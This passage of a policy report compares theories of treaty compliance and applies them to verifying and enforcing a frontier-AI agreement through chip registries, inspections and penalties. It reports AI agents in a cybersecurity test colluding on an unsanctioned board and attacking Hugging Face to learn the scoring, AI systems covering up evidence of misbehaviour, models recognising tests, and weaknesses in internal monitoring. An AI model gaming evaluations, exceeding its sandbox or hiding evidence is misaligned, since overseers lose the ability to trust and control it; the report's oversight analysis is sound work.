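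Downs and colleagues also reinterpret a favourite example of the management school. From 1954 to 1978 a treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The management school credits transparency, because inspectors can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

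### Which side the record supports

The Chayes view fits much of the Montreal Protocol's work. Four governments were in breach because they had not reported their 2024 data. By July 2026 all but Armenia had reported it, without any penalty. The titles of the parties' decisions are often mild too. Three of them, on Iraq and Timor-Leste, refer only to "difficulties faced" by a new party. The view also fits Albania's burnt-out incinerator and Haiti's understaffed aviation oversight.

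An older case supports the same conclusion, though the table omits it because the IAEA alleged no breach. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that inspectors could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. Findlay recounts that both governments came under political pressure and agreed to extra safeguards. Nine months later the Director General reported progress.

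The nuclear record fits the management school much less well. At least six of the nine IAEA episodes (Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and both Iranian cases) involved deliberate concealment, which clearer wording or extra training would not have prevented. Chayes and Chayes could answer that inspectors settle most honest mistakes quietly, so the Board sees only the worst cases. That is probably true, but it means their theory may be right about breaches in general and still explain the most important ones poorly.

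Downs and colleagues predict that deeper demands need bigger penalties, and the nine compelled episodes roughly fit this prediction. The threat of losing some aid was enough to make Mauritania send in its figures, but it took a war to disarm Iraq and years of oil and banking sanctions to bring Iran to a deal. Their argument is hard to prove wrong, though, because if a penalty fails, as the sanctions on North Korea have, one can always say that it was too small. They concede that a government's gains from cheating are very difficult to measure.

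The Montreal Protocol is the best test of Downs and colleagues' theory, because they used it as an example of a shallow treaty, noting that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before it was ratified. It has since become much more demanding. The developing countries it helps have cut their HCFC consumption to 35.9% of their baseline, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the parties did not suspend anyone's treaty rights until 2025. Governments faced a standing threat of penalties throughout, because the treaty always had a trade ban against outsiders and the Fund could withhold money, even though cooperation appears to have deepened with hardly any punishment. Substitutes also became cheaper. Downs and colleagues themselves say that technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

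Later evidence leans towards enforcement but doesn't settle the argument. The managerial explanations account for little in the case of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European air pollution treaty. Its wording was clear, governments had enough time, and those with more political capacity were no better at complying. Julia Morse compared countries on and off FATF's lists and found that the threat of lost business sped up new laws. Statistical methods still can't fully separate a treaty's effect from a state's motives for signing it.

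On balance, management seems to work for governments that are willing but unable to comply, while Downs and colleagues better explain what happens when a government wants what an agreement forbids. Their model explains less well bargains such as the 2015 deal with Iran, where what Iran was offered mattered as well as the pressure on it.

### Six explanations compared

How much a state would have to give up clearly affects whether it complies. Mexico wrote a plan in under three weeks, while North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of sanctions. But several governments gave up things they prized. Syria surrendered its declared chemical stockpile, and Libya its nuclear programme. States also sometimes fail to meet small demands. Tajikistan exceeded its HFC limit by only about 8% in both 2023 and 2024, and by July 2026 it had not submitted the plan the parties had asked for.

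**Power and allies.** Power is a good predictor of which countries will escape a penalty, but a much poorer predictor of which will comply. Russia's veto protected Assad from UN sanctions in 2017, and no government filed a complaint against China over CFC-11. But power does not explain why Russia closed its CFC factories and destroyed its chemical weapons, or why the United States finished destroying its own. Syria's alliance with Russia didn't spare it from disarmament in 2013, since Russia helped write the plan. Weak countries don't always comply quickly either, and Haiti took seven years.

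**Who applies the penalty.** Outsiders compelled five of the nine returns to compliance: foreign governments threatening or using force or sanctions in Iraq, Syria and Iran, aviation regulators in Thailand, and banks in Pakistan. This fits the suggestion by Downs and colleagues in 1996 that the most effective enforcement may well be decentralised. CITES fits less clearly, because its committee makes the decision and other countries' customs officers only carry it out. The loss a penalty causes seems to matter more than who imposes it. Market penalties have failed against Iran, North Korea and Russia, which had already lost most of the business at stake.

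**Removing the need for a new vote makes a penalty more likely to be imposed, but no more damaging to its target.** Under the trade rules in force before 1995, a government accused of breaking them could block the ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization reversed the default, so a ruling now stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues argue that governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the 1990s without this change. Snapback also took effect by default, and ICAO issues safety concerns without a vote by member states. But snapback did not make Iran comply, whereas CITES and FATF got results in Thailand and Pakistan even though they had to take a new decision in every case.

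Aid may help explain compliance, which followed assistance in six episodes. Of Russia's five cases, it complied in the two where foreigners helped to pay, over CFCs and chemical weapons, and the other three are still open. But donors prefer governments that already want to comply, and Russia's funded and unfunded cases differ in many other ways. For example, money could not have persuaded Russia to admit to shooting down an airliner. North Korea is the strongest evidence against the effect of aid. It received fuel oil under the 1994 nuclear deal and millions of dollars from the ozone fund, but the other members consider it in breach of both the nuclear and ozone treaties. Thailand brought its ivory market under control without a comparable fund.

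**Ease of withdrawal.** Only North Korea's nuclear episode ended with the state leaving the treaty. Iraq, Iran and Syria could have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty by the same route but did not, even when they were bombed. A state can also stay in a treaty without complying, as North Korea has with the Montreal Protocol. The possibility of withdrawal probably weakens enforcement before any state leaves, by making the IAEA's Board reluctant to use the penalties it has.

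None of the six explains the record alone, but eight of the nine compelled episodes share three features. The government faced a specific demand that outsiders could check, it still had something valuable to lose, and it could keep or recover it by complying. Iraq is the exception, because disarming did not get its sanctions lifted. The failures usually lacked at least one of the three. Assad could have regained his vote, but it was worth little to him. North Korea can end the HCFC suspension by meeting its limits, but on paper it had almost no imports to lose. This pattern comes from the same cases it explains, so a fair test would need new ones.

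## Whether an AI inspectorate could detect violations

An international inspectorate for frontier AI could probably count chips and find large data centres about as well as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. Establishing what the chips had been computing would be much harder, and nobody can reliably measure how dangerous the resulting model is. No such inspectorate exists, so the best evidence about access comes from AI companies that have let outsiders examine their work. Much of it comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

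### What a treaty could limit

A treaty could limit four things, or require governments to declare them.

| Subject of the limit | What inspectors would measure | Closest existing measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Number of calculations | Yearly production figures under the Montreal Protocol | Better methods make any fixed limit out of date |
| Data centres | Chips and electricity | IAEA accounts of nuclear material | Small or scattered sites |
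| Dangerous capabilities | Results of tests on the model | ICAO safety audit scores | Models may behave differently when tested |
| Use of AI to speed up AI research | Pace of progress, staff's use of AI | None | No agreed unit |

Chips are suited to inspection for the same reasons nuclear material is. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, are harder to track because they fit on a few hard drives and a copy works as well as the original. After inspectors sealed Libya's nuclear equipment and shipped it abroad, Libya no longer had it, but a government that surrendered a model's weights could have kept a copy.

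Limits on AI training usually cap the number of calculations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, give typical caps of 10²⁵ calculations for a single training run and 10²⁰ per second for a cluster of chips. They prefer such caps to testing models for dangerous abilities, because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

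They also concede that progress in algorithms will make any fixed ceiling less effective. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could use an eighth of the permitted compute to build the model the ceiling was meant to prevent. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the ceiling whenever a model matched earlier test results with less compute. That seems sensible, but each reduction would bring smaller sites under the rules, giving inspectors more sites to visit. The IAEA has much less of this problem because the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes from year to year.

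Capability limits would address the danger more directly, but they depend on tests that researchers do not yet trust. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists as a limitation in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check. This is a strong objection to a treaty based on capabilities, but a much weaker one to a treaty based on chips.

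### What the main proposals would establish

Most proposals from 2024 to 2026 include a chip registry. The manufacturer would record each advanced chip and its buyer, later owners would report every sale, and inspectors would compare the registry with the chips in the racks. The registry would show who held the chips but not what they used them for. Governments could start one with serial numbers and export paperwork. Chips sold before the registry began would be the hardest to track, since a country might leave some out of its first declaration. IAEA inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration in 1992 because they could determine the age of its plutonium. Examining declared chips would give inspectors no comparable evidence of how many others a government had hidden.

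On-site monitoring would check that chips stay where their owners declared them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the gates where equipment enters and leaves a data centre, and rates this as highly feasible within two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds two IAEA practices: cameras that show whether they have been tampered with, and checks of a building's design for hidden rooms. It also suggests using suppliers' records to find undeclared sites, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. The equipment for all this largely exists, but no government is willing to let foreign inspectors into data centres.

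Establishing what the chips compute is harder. One approach is to limit the speed of the connections between them, because training a model across many chips requires faster data exchange than answering users' questions generally does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its technical body impose such limits. But the two activities are becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the graded results, so much of the computing looks like ordinary use.

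Another approach is to build controls into the chip, which could keep a record of its work, stop after a set number of calculations or refuse to run without a current licence. This would give the most direct evidence about training, but it is also the least ready approach. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms requiring hardware changes need more development. The inspected government would have to trust that the chip did not leak its secrets, and everyone else would need confidence that the government had not tampered with the chip.

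Staff interviews and whistleblowers need legal protection and a safe way to reach the inspectorate, but no new technology. They could reveal what a company intended and whether it kept a project out of its records. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, although the IAEA's cases have rarely begun with a defector. Insiders would probably help most in open societies, where breaches are harder to hide anyway. They may also become less useful as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project involves.

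All the chip-based methods depend on powerful models being trained on specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that monitoring those chips would no longer be enough if developers could train such models across thousands of ordinary consumer devices.

### Which access rules would transfer

Routine inspection has the best record of any access rule, since governments rarely resist visits to sites they have declared themselves. But occasional visits would establish little about AI, because a data centre can switch from permitted to banned work without moving any equipment. Inspectors or their instruments would have to be there all the time. Under the START I nuclear weapons treaty, as Wasil and colleagues describe, inspectors from the other side stayed permanently at certain facilities and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Its successor, New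 START, dropped the permanent presence, perhaps because of the cost. The draft treaty on superintelligence cites American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without government inspectors on site.

There is little evidence that short-notice inspections on request work, because OPCW members have never requested one and the IAEA's Director General has almost never done so. A fixed quota looks better. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without having to accuse the other of anything. These inspections still depended on consent, and Russia stopped admitting inspectors in August 2022.

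The OPCW's timetable would also be too slow to catch a training run. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ calculations per second would reach 10²⁵ in about 28 hours at full speed, or perhaps three days at the efficiency of real training. A government that can keep inspectors out for five days could finish such a run, copy the weights and erase the records before they entered, but it could not hide the building in that time. Short-notice visits could therefore find undeclared data centres, but to learn what a site had computed, inspectors would need records that its owner could not alter.

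Managed access suits a chemical inspection because the owner can usually cover secret equipment without hiding the evidence. In an AI company, the evidence is often itself the secret, such as the training method or the weights. Inspectors could run their tests on the company's own machines and take away only the results, or a monitoring device could report only whether a run had exceeded the ceiling. Objections over secrecy can block an agreement. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a verification proposal for the biological weapons treaty partly to protect proprietary information. The worry is reasonable, because an inspectorate that holds every company's secrets would be an obvious target for spies. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers in 2026 stole a key to the account METR uses to access public models, and they later probed its systems, though METR believes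 they obtained nothing sensitive.

Independent remote measurement exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, but a training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. Satellites can find large data centres, and heat and electricity use give some idea of how busy they are, but power is a poor guide to computing capacity where a site mixes old chips with new ones or AI chips with ordinary ones. The nearest equivalent to an air sample is testing the model itself, which outsiders can do only after a company releases it.

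Self-reporting works well under the Montreal Protocol for governments that have nothing to hide. Companies also report problems that nobody else has found. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers. The disclosure is to the company's credit, but it also shows that an honest report can be wrong for almost a year. In the same report, Anthropic updated its own threshold for automated AI research. Countries in the Montreal Protocol cannot revise their own limits, and an AI treaty would need the same rule. It would also need figures from a second source, such as chip sales, to compare with the number of chips declared.

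### What AI companies have let METR see

METR's access has grown quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally, which ran in February and March 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

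In one of these reviews, in May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models from earlier in the year posed very little risk of automating research, but found the company's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

The October review was more worrying. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the risk that a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think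 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The effect of such a review under a treaty would depend on the treaty's standard of proof. Under a rule like the IAEA's, which lets the Board act when inspectors cannot rule out diversion, the October review might have been enough to open a case. If inspectors had to show that a model was dangerous, the same review would have cleared the company.

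In its largest assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models.

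METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. No treaty could enforce a limit on the pace of AI progress with such an imprecise measurement. Figures reported under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, can reveal an excess of well under a tonne. Poor access explains little of METR's uncertainty, since Anthropic's own researchers also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

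The company's public and private accounts differed too. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a figure above two plausible. An outsider who saw only the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from that summer's models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

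Readers still have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, which was an improvement on the October review, where Anthropic had a right of veto but removed nothing. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, and publishing them could then worsen the race that a treaty would try to slow. But a foreign government would have little reason to accept the conclusions of an American non-profit whose evidence it could not see. The IAEA also keeps inspection data confidential, but governments accept its reports more readily because its staff come from many countries and its methods are well known.

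Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot restrain the company, because Anthropic can revoke its access at will and the two organisations' staff have close social ties. Gyges is right about revocation. Iran quickly withdrew cooperation from the IAEA despite a legal duty to provide it, and Anthropic has no such duty to METR. METR's critical reviews are evidence that it has kept its independence so far, but they don't show what would happen if it found a danger that threatened a major product.

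### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

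This resembles an OPCW investigation of alleged use more than a routine inspection, because the investigators started from a known event and worked backwards. METR reconstructed who did what, and even why, in far more detail than chemical weapons inspectors usually manage. That is encouraging, but it depends on the records surviving. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and that monitoring tools therefore needed strong protection. Later that month it reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. An AI inspectorate would have to consider that the system under inspection might alter the evidence without its owner's knowledge, a problem nuclear inspectors have never faced.

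### Voluntary, national and international access

All of METR's access is voluntary. So is the outside testing promised in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the text does not bind the two leading AI powers, even politically.

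A national law could remove a company's right to refuse evaluators. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Evaluators with legal powers could presumably see what METR saw without depending on the company's goodwill. But they would report to Washington, and Beijing would have no more reason to trust them than Washington would have to trust Chinese evaluators.

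No government has agreed to let an international body inspect its AI companies or data centres. Governments would have to concede less under a system like ICAO's, in which auditors examine a country's aviation regulator and leave the airlines to that regulator. Wasil and colleagues mention earlier proposals for an international body that would certify national AI regulators. Its auditors could check whether a regulator had legal powers, qualified staff and access to company records, without seeing any model weights. These audits would catch a government that was supervising its companies badly but not one that was helping a company to hide a training run, so they would have to be combined with a chip registry and some right to inspect data centres directly.

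## Which penalties could work for frontier AI

Cutting off chips, cloud computing or customers could probably make most countries comply with an AI agreement. It would be much less effective against the United States and China, which lead in AI and can each veto Security Council sanctions. Between those two, the most credible penalty is for each to withdraw concessions it has made to the other.

### The main proposals

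The best-known idea is an "IAEA for AI". In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, proposed an oversight body similar to the nuclear agency (Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). If governments copied the IAEA closely, a violator would face a public finding, the loss of any technical help, and whatever sanctions the Security Council could agree on.

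*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed certifying countries, on the model of ICAO, FATF and the UN's shipping agency. Each country would license large training runs, the companies behind them and big data centres, and a company that broke the rules could lose its licence. An International AI Organization would check whether national regulators were doing this properly. If a country failed the check, certified countries would refuse products that relied on its AI and could stop selling it chips.

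Other proposals would limit training by treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of them from the campaign group PauseAI, rely mainly on prevention, through export controls, caps on chip production and licences for buyers, but would also have regulators seize illicit chips and fine data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The council could also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to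 military strikes on data centres.

Nobody has tried any of these penalties under an AI treaty, so the ratings below are judgements based on how similar penalties worked elsewhere.

| Penalty | Closest precedent | Against most countries | Against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of votes | Syria at the OPCW | Weak | Weak, unless the vote sets AI limits |
| Referral to the Security Council | Iran, 2006–10 | Possible if no permanent member objects | Either can veto it |
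| Return of penalties without a new vote | Snapback on Iran | Depends on who enforces it | Possible within a bilateral bargain |
| Loss of markets | Thai aviation | Strong for sellers of AI services | Weak |
| Loss of chips and cloud services | HCFC trade with North Korea | Strong | Partial against China, very weak against the United States |
| Trade limits on non-members | Montreal Protocol | Strong if both leading powers join | Weak |
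| Assistance and shared benefits | Multilateral Fund | Useful where chips are scarce | Little effect |

### Votes and referrals

Suspending Syria's vote at the OPCW did not sway Assad because the vote mattered so little to him. A vote on AI limits could matter far more. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the United States and China could each veto changes to the training ceiling. If either government lost its veto, its main rival could set the rules for its AI industry.

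The draft does not list suspension among its penalties, and its Council could hardly impose it. Council decisions need consensus, so if the United States or China broke the treaty, it would have to agree to its own punishment. ICAO avoids this problem by barring Council members from voting on their own disputes. But in a council of two, that rule would make each government the sole judge of the other. A larger council could exclude the accused government and still be a credible judge, though the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted on what they regard as national security.

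Referral to the Security Council has the same flaw, because any permanent member can veto sanctions. The Council sanctioned Iran between 2006 and 2010 because no permanent member used its veto, but it did not sanction Syria because Russia did. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, while their interests in AI regulation diverge. Referral might still work against a third country if Washington and Beijing both felt threatened by its AI programme. It cannot work against either of them, or against a country that one of them decides to protect.

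### Penalties that return without a new vote

Snapback restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 without giving Russia or China a chance to veto them. This was possible only because Iran had earlier received sanctions relief that other governments could take away. Russia and China then weakened the penalty by refusing to apply the restored sanctions.

A deal between the United States and China could avoid that weakness, because each government would restore its own tariffs or export controls. The two governments also have concessions to exchange. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that their November talks covered about $60 billion in tariff cuts and that both sides agreed to maintain their trade truce. Neither government has linked these concessions to AI limits, but a treaty could link them.

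The main doubt is whether losing such concessions would hurt enough to deter cheating. In the tariff model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, a country that cheats gains for a while and then suffers retaliation. The threat deters much less if cheating brings a lasting advantage. A government that expected a secret training run to put it years ahead in weapons and industry might accept the tariffs. Trade retaliation therefore seems better suited to enforcing a moderate limit than to enforcing a complete ban on more capable models.

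### Loss of markets

Thailand rebuilt its aviation regulator because its airlines had routes to lose, and because other governments could easily recognise Thai airliners and refuse to let them land. Many countries hope to sell AI services abroad, so they too would have business to lose, but other governments would find those services harder to recognise.

Trager and colleagues propose that certified countries refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Customs officers inspecting a shipment of car brakes cannot tell which AI model an engineer used to design them, and the manufacturer may not know which model its software supplier relies on. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban would be much more practical for cloud contracts and subscriptions to AI models, where the seller is known.

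The certification proposal deals well with governments' reluctance to punish a friend. To be certified, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. A government that wanted to spare a violator would then have to change that law, whereas under most treaties it only needs to do nothing. But if one large market left, others might follow, and the system could unravel.

Certification also needs a common standard. ICAO's auditors can ask every government the same questions because members agreed on aviation standards first. AI regulation is less uniform, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Almost all twenty jurisdictions cover similar subjects, but their rules differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define which models their rules cover, only the European Union and South Korea also set a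 numerical trigger. These differences are a serious obstacle, but certification could still work, since FATF evaluates countries with very different legal systems by looking at results.

Threatening the United States with the loss of markets would not work well. Businesses in many countries depend on American models, so a government that banned those models would immediately hurt its own economy. FATF has never grey-listed a G7 country.

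### Chips and cloud services

Control over chips is the most powerful form of leverage that AI offers and nuclear technology lacks, because so few companies make them. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. Probably two or three plants can make most AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines those plants need.

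This leverage works only if the suppliers act together. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used that rule to hinder updates to the control lists, forcing other members to adopt new controls outside the agreement. An AI treaty would therefore need to let suppliers stop shipments without the target's consent.

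The United States already uses chip controls for its own purposes and, according to BigGo Finance, tightened restrictions on exports to China just before the November summit. A threat to withhold chips means less to a country that already cannot buy the best ones. Safety restrictions failed against Russian airlines for the same reason, because they had already lost their Western routes. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese compliance and restore them after a breach. But it would have to give up an advantage it values, and Beijing would have to believe that its access really depended on compliance. Each new restriction also gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, which weakens the threat over time.

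The threat is even weaker against the United States, because an American company designs most of the chips and Taiwan, which makes them, relies on American support for its security.

Cutting off new chips also takes years to reduce what a country can do. Suppose its chips last four years and are evenly spread in age. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the three-quarters of the chips left after one year could do as much as 2.25 times the original stock could before the penalty. The half left after two years could do as much as 4.5 times the original stock. The country would fall behind rivals that were still buying chips, but it could keep building more capable models than before.

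A cloud provider can close an account the same day, so losing cloud services is a strong penalty for a country or company that rents its computing power, though it is useless against a country with its own data centres. The draft would also allow devices that let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely when inspectors could not verify how they were being used. That would make the penalty immediate for everyone, but few governments would install a switch that a rival or a hacker might use against them.

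### Trade limits on outsiders and shared benefits

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members applied automatically, and the treaty's members included most of the main suppliers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft follows this approach. It would let members buy AI chips from one another but bar them from selling chips to non-members.

Almost every country needs imported chips, so a ban on selling them to non-members would be a strong reason to join, as long as the United States and China were both already members. If only the United States joined, China could sell its own chips to countries that stayed out. The ban would therefore work well for extending a US-China agreement to other countries, but not for getting the two powers to agree in the first place.

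Outsiders might also see a chip club as a cartel. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN, under which countries would hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. According to Hatz, a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. A club run by the countries with the most chips would invite the same suspicion.

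Shared benefits could make the club more acceptable. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes that members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict non-members' access to key inputs. The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which China and India insisted on before they joined. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share.

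The operators of a shared pool could also impose a mild, reversible penalty by suspending a country's access, without seizing anything. A similar threat, the loss of ozone funding, quickly got Mauritania to report its data. But the countries that most need a shared pool are the least likely to train a dangerous model, and the United States and China don't need one.

### Companies and released weights

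Treaties bind governments, but companies train most frontier models. Pressure on a government can reach its companies, as when foreign regulators restricted Thailand's air routes and Thailand then grounded a dozen of its own airlines. Companies may be easier to compel than governments, because a lost licence or a large fine directly threatens their business. Enforcement would be harder if a government protected a leading company because it saw the company as a national asset. An international body would then have to treat the company's breach as the government's own.

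Penalties cannot undo some breaches, such as publishing a model's weights, because anyone can then copy them and no one can recall the copies. Two models whose weights are already public used more computing than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used roughly four times the limit, and gpt-oss-120B, an American one, used roughly five times.

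In eight of the nine episodes of compelled compliance, the government could keep or recover something by complying. That incentive would be missing after a model's weights were published, because a government cannot comply with a demand to withdraw them. A treaty could demand something else, such as surrendering some chips, but the main purpose of a penalty would be to deter the next release. Enforcement would do more good earlier, by stopping an unlicensed training run before it produced weights to publish.

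### How fast a penalty would have to be

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The OPCW took 49 months to suspend Syria's rights after the sarin attacks at Latamenah. If the pace held during a procedure of that length, time horizons would double 13.6 times, growing about 12,500-fold.

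| Step | Time taken | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation due under the draft AI treaty | 5 days | 0.05 | 3% |
| Snapback clock | 30 days | 0.3 | 21% |
| First lost air routes, Thailand | 2 months | 0.6 | 47% |
| FATF's usual year to improve | 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| IAEA aid cut, North Korea | 25 months | 6.9 | 120-fold |
| Suspension of rights, Syria | 49 months | 13.6 | 12,500-fold |
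| First UN sanctions, Iran | 52 months | 14.4 | 22,000-fold |

The table shows that even FATF, whose penalties work fairly well, gives governments a year, which is probably too long for an AI agreement. The bottom rows are only illustrative. Few trends this steep last for four years, and a treaty that limited training would be meant to slow this one. A model with twice the time horizon is also not twice as dangerous.

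Speed matters less for some breaches. A large data centre takes many months to build, so inspectors who found one early would have time to act. A late penalty can also deter if governments are certain it will come. Delay is most harmful once a banned model exists, because its owner can copy it and use it to build the next one while diplomats dispute the evidence.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

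Automatic and provisional measures are the obvious response to the speed problem. ICAO's staff can already declare a safety concern without a vote by member states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would let the head of its technical body change the training limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The technical body could also order a pause in a monitored training run that showed worrying results.

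Acting early means punishing some innocent parties. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, of which five are breaking the rules, and their system flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would raise about 24 alarms, roughly 20 of them false, so a rule that punished every flagged site would be wrong about four times out of five.

A provisional measure should do little harm and be easy to reverse. Pausing one training run for two weeks delays a company and costs it money, whereas cutting a whole country off from cloud services could disrupt its hospitals and banks. A rival might also raise false alarms to slow a competitor. The OPCW's rules on challenge inspections partly address this by letting its Council consider charging the costs to a state that abuses the procedure. An AI body could similarly compensate companies that it had wrongly stopped.

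The draft's Protective Actions fail this test. Any member could sabotage or attack another country's data centres on "credible evidence" of a banned project, and the Executive Council would review the action only afterwards. The attack could not be undone if the evidence was wrong, as it was about Iraq in 2003. Even an accurate strike can end inspections, as happened in Iran. Defenders of the provision can say that frightened governments would take such action anyway, and that the draft at least makes it a last resort and requires a public explanation.

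The draft also asks members not to retaliate against a justified attack, but such restraint is hard to imagine between two nuclear powers. Some strategists think mutual vulnerability could itself prevent a breach. Hatz describes a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back because the other could cripple its AI infrastructure. This would need no international body, but it depends on both sides detecting a secret project in time and correctly judging how the other would respond.

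### Whether the nuclear comparison helps

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, that software is harder to track than uranium, and that private companies dominate its development. They also argue that AI changes too quickly for a slow institution, and that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Several point out that the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement.

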